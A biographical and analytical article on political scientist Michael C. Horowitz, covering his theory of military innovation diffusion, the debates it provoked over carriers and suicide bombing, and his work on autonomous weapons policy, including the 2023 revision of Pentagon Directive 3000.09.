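# Michael C. Horowitz: career in military-technology research, at Penn and in the Pentagon

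## Education and The Diffusion of Military Power, 2000–2010

Michael C. Horowitz (born 1978) is an American political scientist who studies how armed forces adopt new technology and how that affects the balance of power. He teaches at the University of Pennsylvania and directs Perry World House, its global policy institute. From April 2022 to August 2024 he served on the policy staff of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where his work included policy on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The dates in the table up to August 2024 come from his résumé on the University of Pennsylvania website. The outside posts he has taken since then come from his biography at WestExec, a Washington consulting firm.

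| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | Research assistant, Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) |
| 2003–2004 | Researcher, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) |
| 2004–2007 | Analyst, Long Term Strategy Project; fellowships at Harvard |
| 2007–present | University of Pennsylvania: assistant professor, associate professor (2011), professor (2017) |
| 2013 | International Affairs Fellow in OSD Policy |
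| 2014–2017, 2018–2022 | Consultant to OSD Policy |
| 2015–2022 | Perry World House: associate director, interim director (2019), director (2020) |
| April 2022–August 2024 | Department of Defense: director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office; deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities |
| 2024–present | Director of Perry World House; senior fellow, Council on Foreign Relations; senior advisor, WestExec |

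Horowitz grew up in Lexington, Massachusetts, and earned a BA in political science at Emory University in Atlanta in 2000. That year he was on the team that won the National Debate Tournament, the American college championship. He then went to CSIS, a Washington think tank, and co-wrote two of its publications on homeland defense. The first came out in December 2000, nine months before the September 11 attacks. After a year at SAIC, a defense contractor, he was an analyst for the Long Term Strategy Project while he worked on his doctorate in government at Harvard.

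Three Harvard centers supported Horowitz's doctorate: the Olin Institute for Strategic Studies in 2004–2005, then the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs and the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs in 2005–2006. He stayed at Belfer as a postdoctoral fellow in 2006–2007, although his résumé dates the PhD to 2007.

His early co-authors were already established in the study of war. With Dan Reiter of Emory, he published statistical tests of when aerial bombing works, using data from 1917 to 1999. Two papers followed in 2005, one with Stephen P. Rosen, a Harvard scholar of military innovation, and one with Rose McDermott and Allan Stam on age, regime type and violence. By June 2006 he was writing about diffusion, the spread of an innovation from one military to another. In *Book Review*, he assessed an earlier collection on the subject edited by Emily Goldman and Leslie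 Eliason (Horowitz 2006).

Horowitz developed his dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, into a book of the same title. The dissertation's abstract already contains the term "adoption capacity theory" and the book's central claim about money and organization. Horowitz joined the Penn faculty in 2007, and Princeton University Press published the book in 2010.

### Adoption capacity

In the book, Horowitz asks why some new ways of fighting spread widely while others stay with one or two countries, and who gains power as a result. He argues that the answer depends on adoption capacity, a military's financial and organizational ability to take up a new way of fighting. A military can want an innovation and buy the equipment but still fail to adopt it.

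The theory covers what Horowitz calls major military innovations, which are large changes in how leading militaries fight rather than single pieces of hardware. Nikolaj Hoejer (2018) sets out its steps in a long and mostly critical *Book Review* for the Yale Review of International Studies, an undergraduate journal. Each innovation has a "demonstration point", when a first mover shows other states roughly what the innovation can do. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other states must then respond. They can try to adopt the innovation or build something to counter it, and they can also change their alliances by balancing against the first mover, siding with it or becoming neutral.

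Financial intensity, one of the two components of adoption capacity, is the cost of mobilizing the resources that an innovation needs. It depends mostly on the hardware's unit price. Horowitz rates a technology with civilian uses as less financially intense than a purely military one.

The other half, organizational capital, is harder to pin down. Horowitz describes it as a "virtual stockpile of change assets", the part of military strength that lies in doctrine, education and training. He does not measure it directly, but through three indicators:

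- Critical task focus is how narrowly a military defines its job. The US Marine Corps defines its goals more broadly than the US Army, and so should find change easier. The evidence here is the military's internal documents.
- Experimentation is how much a military spends on trying out disruptive ideas, which Horowitz reads from budgets.
- Organizational age is the time since a change of regime or a defeat in a major war. Older organizations should be more rigid.

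Horowitz measures the organizational capital an innovation requires by the level the first mover had. He predicts that innovations requiring more money or organizational capital will spread more slowly, and that any given state will be less likely to attempt them. He also predicts that a state that attempts one will succeed only if it has more money and organizational capital than the innovation requires.

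The theory also predicts who benefits from an innovation. Expensive innovations "help the rich get richer", as Horowitz put it in *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview on a Center for a New American Security blog. Innovations that demand a lot of reorganization can hurt the leading powers, because the routines that made them good at the old way of fighting hinder the new one. His example is blitzkrieg and the fall of France in 1940. The difficulty of reorganizing also protects the first adopter, because rivals need longer to catch up.

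Horowitz chose four cases that differ on the two dimensions. The ratings are his, as the Yale Review of International Studies reports them.

| Case | Financial demand | Organizational demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Very few navies adopted carrier warfare |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Slow spread; a wider gap between major powers and the rest |
| Battleships, around 1900 | Medium | Medium | Newer naval powers such as Germany gained on Britain |
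| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Young groups adopted it; many older ones did not |

### The carrier case

Carriers show most clearly why Horowitz separates a technology from the practice built around it. *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine*, a study on the US Navy's history website, divides the carrier revolution into five stages. The first three are the science of aeronautics, the airplane, and the carrier with its aircraft. A navy that has bought a ship and some planes still has to develop the last two, the carrier air strike as an operational concept, then a new force structure and doctrine.

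Horowitz's chapter on aircraft carriers describes how few navies adopted carrier warfare. According to the main findings quoted in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*'s review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, carrier technology spread further than carrier warfare did after the Second World War. Because carrier warfare was expensive and difficult, a larger share of naval powers than in earlier rounds of naval change left the competition, sided with the United States or looked for another way to challenge it. Submarines and anti-ship missiles became a "vastly more preferred strategy" than acquiring fleet carriers. Horowitz told CNAS that there were too few adopters for regression to be of much use, so he relied on case studies and simple descriptive statistics.

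The interwar years fit the organizational half of the theory rather well. Britain ended the First World War with a wide lead in carriers over the United States and Japan, but by 1939 all its carriers and aircraft were obsolete. American naval aviators had their own bureau to argue for the planes they needed, while the British had to compete for resources inside a single air service.

The US Navy was the dominant player when carriers displaced the battleship, which fits Horowitz's theory less well. *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine* calls this one of the few cases in which a dominant player carried through such a change. Horowitz can answer that the US Navy had unusually high organizational capital. But if the first mover's own level of organizational capital sets the requirement, the first mover will always meet it, so his answer needs evidence that does not depend on knowing who succeeded.

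Hoejer makes a similar criticism of the whole theory. He argues that because Horowitz never quite defines organizational capital, it is easy to conclude that a state had enough of it because the state succeeded. The three indicators are meant to prevent this. Task focus and experimentation partly do, because a researcher can in principle score both before the outcome is known. Age is a weaker indicator, since an old organization may be rigid or may have lasted because it adapts well.

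Hoejer also objects that Horowitz defines the adoption of carrier warfare so strictly, as something like operating a full carrier group with its escorts, that only the United States qualifies. France's *Charles de Gaulle*, which launches jets by catapult, is a good counterexample. Hoejer also names Britain's *Queen Elizabeth* class, full carriers that fly strike jets, though the first of them entered service only after the book came out. His other examples, a British helicopter carrier and American amphibious transport docks, are weaker because neither carries an air wing of strike jets. His suggestion that adoption should be a matter of degree seems right, and it would do little damage to the theory, since France would count as a partial adopter.

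Hoejer's broadest complaint is that the theory leaves out demand. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies, which suggests that a state that wants an innovation badly enough will find the money. Horowitz's nuclear chapter partly answers this in a passage quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly. He argues that the financial barrier falls over time as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, and that a state can invest gradually. He claims only that capacity is necessary to explain how innovations spread, and accepts that threats, domestic politics and norms also affect what states attempt.

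Horowitz told CNAS that if new weapons undermined carriers, fighters and bombers, the United States' expertise with those platforms could slow its shift to uncrewed combat aircraft or cyber operations. He recommended funding basic research and encouraging experimentation, an argument he later made at the Pentagon.

The book won the Edgar S. Furniss Book Award from Ohio State's Mershon Center, the Best Book Award of the International Studies Association's security section and the 2011 Lasswell Prize of the Society of Policy Scientists. Erickson (2011), in *Michael C. Horowitz, The Diffusion of Military Power*, reproduces warm endorsements, but these are weaker evidence of the book's reception because Reiter, who called it "a triumph", had been Horowitz's co-author, and John Nagl was president of CNAS, where Horowitz had recently been a fellow.

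### The dispute over suicide bombing

The most serious published challenge concerns suicide bombing, the case furthest from conventional armies. Horowitz had argued since at least 2008, in FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism*, that it is better understood as a military innovation for non-state groups than as something exotic. The tactic costs little but changes how a group works, including how it recruits and trains. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), he points out that terrorist training traditionally covers evading capture and resisting interrogation, which a suicide attacker does not need.

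Terrorist groups also learn suicide bombing from one another. Before the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, al-Qaeda sent operatives to study with Hezbollah, despite deep religious differences, because Hezbollah had the expertise. Al-Qaeda had little operational history to unlearn, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA had a lot and never adopted the tactic. In a study of 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which had adopted suicide bombing, Horowitz found that younger groups and groups with ties to religiously motivated networks were more likely to adopt it. Foreign occupation, the main cause in Robert Pape's theory, probably did not predict adoption.

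Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalyzed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support adoption capacity theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015 on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international history and security. The Gillis' answer, *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, quotes his reply at length.

Their most damaging criticism is about how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year has an "age" of 23. The variable records when a group began but doesn't measure how long it had to grow bureaucratic. This matters because 18 of the 41 adopters formed after September 11, 2001. They may have adopted suicide bombing because they were flexible, or because they formed when the tactic was famous and the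 war on terror was producing groups that wanted to use it.

Horowitz answered that founding date is the right measure for testing the theory. Suicide bombing began in the early 1980s, so groups formed before 1981 should be less likely to adopt it than groups formed later. He also tried another measure of age, controlled for a group's last year of activity, and dropped groups that had disappeared before 1987. The Gillis welcomed the new tests but said they still cannot separate flexibility from the influence of the era. The Gillis have the stronger argument here, because founding dates can show that newer groups adopted suicide bombing more often but not why.

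The argument over size is more evenly balanced. The Gillis proposed the number of members as a better measure of rigidity because Clayton Christensen's work on disruptive innovation, whose vocabulary Horowitz uses, focuses more on large firms than on old ones. Horowitz replied that size was inappropriate for testing his theory and that he had drawn on a wider management literature. The Gillis then cited a footnote in his 2010 article in which he suggested that size might reduce adoption and regretted the lack of data. Horowitz made one valid objection, that their size categories were coarse and put groups of 100 and 1,000 members in the same band. His own tests with size gave results much like theirs, showing either no effect or a positive one.

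The Gillis also argued for a rival explanation, that groups turn to suicide bombing when they face armies too strong to attack by ordinary means. They measured an army's strength by its mechanization, the number of tanks and other armored vehicles per hundred soldiers. Groups that faced more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt the tactic. Once the Gillis included mechanization, the key variable in Horowitz's theory was not significant at the 5% level in seven of nine models.

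Horowitz objected that tanks have little to do with the bases, police stations and buses that suicide bombers usually attack, and that the data stop in 2001, before the decade with the most suicide bombing. The Gillis replied that 76.7% of attacks hit security or political targets, which are generally well protected. They had left out later data because the threat of terrorism itself pushed military spending up after 2001. That is a fair reason, but the omission leaves their explanation untested in the period when many of the adopters appeared. They concede that mechanization is an imperfect proxy and call for the later data themselves.

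It therefore remains unclear whether organizational rigidity kept older groups from adopting suicide bombing. Settling the question would require better records of how long groups were active and how they made decisions. The Gillis did not reject the wider theory. They called the book a cornerstone of the field, and in separate work that drew on it, they found that organizational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare.

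## Research at Penn, Perry World House and think tanks, 2007–2022

Horowitz rose from assistant professor to full professor in his first ten years at Penn. In 2010, students in Pi Sigma Alpha, the political science honor society, gave him their Henry Teune Award for undergraduate teaching. An article he wrote with Matt Levendusky won the *Journal of Politics* prize for the best paper of 2012. It was about audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a threat and then back down.

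In 2017, the International Studies Association gave Horowitz the Karl Deutsch Award, his main career award. It goes each year to a scholar who is under 40 or within ten years of defending a dissertation. According to his résumé on the University of Pennsylvania website, it recognizes the body of publications judged to have contributed most to the study of international relations and peace research.

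### Perry World House and the think tanks

Penn founded Perry World House in 2015 to bring policymakers to campus and involve students and faculty in global policy. Horowitz was associate director under its founding director, the law professor William Burke-White. The Daily Pennsylvanian, Penn's student newspaper, reported that Horowitz succeeded him in February 2020 after seven months as interim director. The institute holds public events and has offered faculty $10,000 grants to make their courses more relevant to policy. Horowitz told the paper that he wanted the institute to host both Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and the vice president of Ecuador talking about biodiversity.

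His own research contributions were mostly on AI and forecasting. In February 2020 he and many Penn colleagues sent advice to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that he also consulted for. A year later Perry World House published his white paper on geopolitical forecasting and worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on a survey of where AI researchers wanted to live. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Perry World House, became his most frequent co-author on AI.

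Horowitz held these think-tank posts while working at Penn:

| Organization | Dates | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2007–2009 | Non-resident fellow |
| CNAS | 2014–2021 | Adjunct senior fellow; research director of its AI and national security task force |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | 2008–2021 | Senior fellow |
| International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation and Political Violence | 2008–2012 | Associate fellow |
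| CSIS | 2014–2019 | Senior associate |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2021–2022 | Senior fellow for defense technology and innovation |

CNAS was the most important think tank for his AI work. With co-authors, he published papers on autonomous weapons there, as well as a 2018 guide to AI for policymakers and a 2019 blueprint for American AI policy. At the Council on Foreign Relations, his job was to research and write about defense technology and to work with the council's cyber policy program, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Council on Foreign Relations invites PWH Director Michael Horowitz*.

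### Leaders, drones and forecasting

Horowitz did much of his research outside AI with Allan Stam, Cali Ellis and Matthew Fuhrmann. He, Stam and Ellis compiled a dataset on the life experiences of political leaders and wrote *Why Leaders Fight* (2015). He and Stam also studied how a leader's military service affects later decisions to use force. He and Fuhrmann examined the link between a leader's past as a rebel and the spread of nuclear weapons. This research is partly about who wants weapons, a question his first book had largely left aside.

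The drone research is closer to that book. Horowitz and Fuhrmann built a dataset of which countries had acquired drones and used it to study military innovation. Sarah Kreps joined them for a 2016 article on the consequences of drone proliferation. Horowitz and Fuhrmann later worked with Joshua Schwartz to study which states acquire armed drones, and whether such drones had reduced terrorism in 18 countries.

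Horowitz also worked with the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers on predicting world events. With others, they wrote a 2015 article on how to find and train "superforecasters", people whose predictions are unusually accurate. The 2021 Perry World House white paper grew out of the same interest.

### Defining an autonomous weapon

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. By early 2015, 54 organizations had joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and governments had begun talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. CNAS set up a project on the subject with money from the MacArthur Foundation. Horowitz worked on it with Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led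 the working group that drafted the directive.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz argue that people use "autonomy" to mean three different things: how much control a human keeps over a machine, how complex the machine is, and what task it does. A land mine and a toaster are both simple devices that work without supervision, but the land mine is more worrying because of its task. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a human or a machine does a particular task, which for weapons is choosing the specific target.

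- **A human chooses the target.** Homing weapons work this way. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 meters toward a ship the crew had picked, then steered by the noise of the propeller.
- **The weapon chooses while a human supervises.** At least 30 countries had or were developing defensive systems of this kind, such as the American Patriot, to shoot down missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.
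- **The weapon chooses without supervision.** The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into any that fit its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz found no other weapon of its type in service.

The Harpy, a weapon that attacks radars, differs from a homing missile mainly in how long it can fly, not in how intelligent it is. It can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM, an American homing missile that also attacks radars, flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to know where the radar is before firing. The person launching a Harpy knows only what type of target it will attack and roughly where. Scharre and Horowitz therefore define an autonomous weapon system as one meant to attack targets that no human has specifically chosen.

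This is a good definition because it depends on what the human has decided, which is easier to establish than whether a machine "decides" anything. They support it less convincingly by assuming that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet and inferring that any definition covering many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. But by their own definition, the defensive systems in those 30 countries are autonomous weapons under human supervision, so they have to treat these systems as an exception.

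Scharre and Horowitz thought it premature to call for a treaty ban before understanding what it would cover. They credited campaigners with raising the issue, but complained that the campaign had not said clearly what it wanted to ban.

### "Meaningful human control" and the case for a ban

The best argument for a ban would apply even if the weapons never mistook a civilian for a soldier. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who supports a ban, holds that the laws of war already require human judgment in each decision to kill, and he bases this on human dignity. On his view, weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgment, which a machine cannot make because it is not a moral agent.

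There are also two more practical arguments. If an autonomous weapon malfunctions and kills the wrong people, perhaps nobody is accountable, because no human chose those targets. Competition could also push militaries to field weapons they only partly control, and one fault could then cause many wrongful attacks. In 2013 the disarmament group Article 36 turned these concerns into a demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons.

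Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to say what the phrase should mean. They proposed three conditions:

1. The operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon.
2. The operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon so that trained operators can control it.

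Someone who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on fails the test, even though a human technically fires each shot.

Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. They argued that soldiers have lacked both since at least the invention of the catapult. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but people don't usually think the pilot has lost control of the weapon.

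That deals with the committee's wording but not with the argument from dignity. Horowitz and Scharre did not say whether meaningful human control is only a way to comply with existing law or a new requirement that could make an otherwise lawful weapon illegal. Supporters of a ban need it to be a new requirement. They also did not say which decision a human has to control. An officer who launches a Harpy may have good reason to think that every radar in the area is a lawful target. If that is enough, the Harpy can be under meaningful human control. Article 36 wanted the operator to know why a specific object was a target, and it is hard to see how the Harpy could meet that standard.

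When CNAS addressed the UN meeting in April 2015, it took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept of meaningful human control (CNAS, 2015). In *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) advised delegates to look next at strategic stability, meaning whether autonomous weapons would make war or escalation more likely. States later agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus goes no further, and that even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires.

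### The 2016 experiment on public opinion

Human Rights Watch had also appealed to public opinion. The Martens Clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that a majority opposed autonomous weapons. Carpenter reported that opposition was highest among active-duty troops.

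In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz tested how firm that opposition was. He asked some respondents a version of Carpenter's question without any context. Others first read a scenario, which varied in whether the weapons would protect US troops and whether they were more effective than the alternatives. Without context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to argue that public opposition meant the weapons violated the Martens Clause.

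Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz's scenarios gave people reasons to favor the weapons and none to oppose them. He had not asked about civilian deaths or malfunctions, although respondents in her own survey had raised such fears unprompted. She also argued that conscience limits people when they have practical reasons to do something, so showing that some people give way to those reasons does not show that the public has no moral objection.

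In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He said he had tested whether context changes attitudes, and argued that politicians and campaigners will always supply context. He denied that the study was biased, since some respondents read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. But he accepted that no scenario made them definitely worse, and he expected that one would increase opposition. He noted that his respondents were a convenience sample and did not represent the population, though their baseline results resembled Carpenter's.

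Carpenter's argument about the law is the stronger one. The experiment shows that favorable information can raise support for the weapons, which is useful to people campaigning for or against a ban. But it provides little evidence about whether the underlying objection is moral, and the only answers given without prompting still leaned against the weapons.

Horowitz later took up that question. In *Morally Opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) used two waves of a large US election survey and found that moral concerns about autonomous weapons persist. In the version published in 2026, they report that moral conviction is common but that people oppose the weapons for different reasons. Some views depend on results, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians. These findings are closer to Carpenter's position than the 2016 article was, but they also support Horowitz's point that opposition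 is not uniform.

It is less clear how far any of this applies outside the United States. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a more recent cross-national experiment, notes that earlier experiments studied almost only Americans and often used scenarios with terrorist targets, which may have inflated support.

### The survey of machine-learning researchers

AI researchers were much more opposed to autonomous weapons than the general public was. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Horowitz designed the study with Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, and Kahn was a co-author. The team emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

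Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI and rated their support for other researchers working on each, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Military use | Average rating | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Of the respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out in public. A majority supported Google's 2018 decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze images, while 9% opposed the decision.

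The researchers also distrusted the military. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73, compared with 1.56 in a 2018 sample of the American public. The United Nations scored 1.74 among researchers and 1.06 among the public. The Minerva Research Initiative, the Defense Department's social science program, partly funded the study.

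In the survey, 68% of respondents also thought AI safety research deserved higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The two surveys defined AI safety differently, so some of the increase may come from the wording.

The results on logistics are probably the most useful for a defense ministry, because they show that most researchers did not reject all military work. The figures on resigning call for more caution, because they record what people said they would do in a hypothetical case. Academics were also more likely than others to reply, and they may find it easier to threaten to resign. The survey is good evidence of what researchers thought soon after the Maven protests, but it dates from three years before ChatGPT and is not good evidence of what they think now.

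### Confidence-building measures

From 2020, Horowitz wrote more about how rival states could manage military AI without banning it. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) proposed borrowing confidence-building measures from the Cold War. These are voluntary steps between states, such as sharing information or agreeing on conduct, that lower the risk of accidental conflict. On January 12, 2021, *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) put the idea to the incoming administration. CNAS published the most detailed version, *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021), the same day.

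Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, since military spending on AI was still modest. They worried more that states would cut testing short for fear that rivals would deploy first. They were also concerned about how autonomous systems would behave in a crisis. Unlike a ship's captain, who can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an autonomous boat will only follow its programming.

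One proposal was therefore an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet a rival's forces. It was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous maneuvers between the American and Soviet navies. States could agree, for example, that an autonomous vessel would never fire first, and set up a hotline for incidents. Violations would be visible because other states can see what a vessel does, even if they cannot inspect its software. But states abandon such rules when they gain by breaking them. Early 20th-century rules required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships. Surfacing exposed the submarines to attack, and the rules collapsed in the First World War. The United States and China already had two agreements of this kind for crewed ships and aircraft, but incidents between them continued.

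Horowitz and Scharre also proposed that nuclear powers promise to have a human make every decision to launch. This would rule out "dead hand" systems, which retaliate automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. They acknowledged that a state afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike may feel safer with automatic retaliation, and without it may be more tempted to launch early on a false alarm. They suggested banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines and bombers as well. That should be easier to agree on because, as far as they knew, no state had deployed any, although Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

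Horowitz and Scharre also wanted states to publish how they test military AI, without revealing what the systems can do. If this worked, rivals would have fewer accidents but also more effective weapons. They said a government would have to weigh these effects against each other, but did not say which matters more.

Historical evidence only moderately supports such measures. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but both sides mostly avoided using firearms, which probably limited deaths. Horowitz and Scharre say the measures are no panacea and depend on shared interests. They suggested that like-minded countries adopt a non-binding statement of principles if the major powers could not agree. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 took that form.

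## Pentagon service, 2022–2024

Horowitz first worked at the Pentagon in 2013, when he took leave from Penn for a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship in OSD Policy, the policy staff of the defense secretary's office. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House Director Michael Horowitz to serve*, he worked on budget cuts, drone policy and the choice of weapons. He also contributed to the Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy review that the department had to carry out every four years. The Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, where the newspaper places the fellowship, did not exist yet. He later consulted for OSD Policy and for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

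In April 2022, Horowitz joined the Defense Department as the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. On July 10, 2023, he became deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, also a new post, and held it until August 8, 2024. Some biographies give the second title for the whole period, but he did not hold it for the first 15 months. He was still an office director in early 2023, when the Pentagon revised its policy on autonomous weapons and the United States launched the Political Declaration.

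### Two offices become one

Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, had created the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to give the policy staff more influence over how fast the military adopted new technology. The office covered AI and autonomy, hypersonic weapons, directed energy and biotechnology. The department later merged it with the Force Development Office, which handled the policy staff's part in the budget and in the classified guidance for planning it. In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz explained that the department merged the two because much of his office's work was about how future forces could use these technologies. The merged office worked on both AI policy and the budget.

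The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was responsible for getting AI into use across the department. Horowitz's office worked on what the military wanted AI for, how that fitted the National Defense Strategy, and how it related to the rest of the government. He acknowledged that the two offices shared the work on many policy questions.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, interviewed Horowitz and asked him to rate the department's adoption capacity, the central idea of Horowitz's first book. Horowitz said it was improving but needed more work. He pointed to a record research budget in fiscal year 2023, more spending on experiments and the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Experimentation was one of the book's indicators, but his evidence was mostly budgets and new organizations, and he said little about whether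 units were training or fighting differently. One of his few concrete examples was the Army's attempt to use AI to sort files for promotion boards.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

People inside and outside the Pentagon had misread Directive 3000.09 for years. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the common claim that US policy requires a "human in the loop" for every weapon; the phrase never appears in the policy. Horowitz told CSIS that outsiders suspected the department of "building killer robots in the basement", while some officials believed the directive banned autonomous weapons.

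In 2022, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the directive's full review, FedScoop reported in *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Officials who thought department policy banned such weapons would have had no reason to propose one. Or there may simply have been nothing to review, since the United States was not publicly known to be developing any weapon that needed it.

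The revision began because department rules require the Pentagon to revisit its directives every ten years. In a May 2022 interview with Breaking Defense, *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon*, Horowitz said he expected to keep the directive's basic approach. Some of the updates were clerical. The 2012 text gave a role in the review to an under secretary whose job the Pentagon had since divided between two people. The text also predated the department's AI ethics principles and the CDAO.

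Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. It bans no weapon, but it requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials unless exempt.

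Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. The radar-hunting Harpy is an autonomous weapon by this test, as it was under Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 definition.

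The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- defensive systems that fire at objects rather than people, under an operator's supervision, to protect bases or crewed vehicles from very fast or very large attacks
- similar supervised systems that defend drones and uncrewed vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

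The exemption for base and vehicle defense covers missile defenses like the Patriot. Mines and cyber capabilities fall outside the directive altogether.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice, from three officials each time.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows for human judgment, limits attacks to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
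| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Realistic tests assess performance; operators have adequate training; engineers can reprogram the system quickly; a full legal review is complete |

If a weapon cannot finish an attack within its limits of time and area, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This rule matters for weapons that use AI because new software can change what a weapon does without a change in hardware. The deputy secretary can waive the whole process in "cases of urgent military need".

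Requests for review went to Horowitz as director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The revision also created a working group to support the reviewers and tell the military services whether a given weapon needed review. The group's members came from the policy, acquisition, research, testing and legal staffs, the CDAO and the Joint Staff (DefenseScoop, 2023).

At the release, Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The experts whom Breaking Defense (2023) interviewed a few weeks later largely agreed. They thought the working group and a new flow chart had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without adding major limits on the weapons.

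### The critics and Horowitz's defense

The clearer process did not satisfy opponents of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objected that the directive still permitted any weapon that senior officials approved. By then more than 70 countries supported a treaty with prohibitions. Human Rights Watch wanted bans on weapons that select targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. It also objected that the directive did not specify what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The directive kept its waiver and did not cover the CIA, which had used armed drones.

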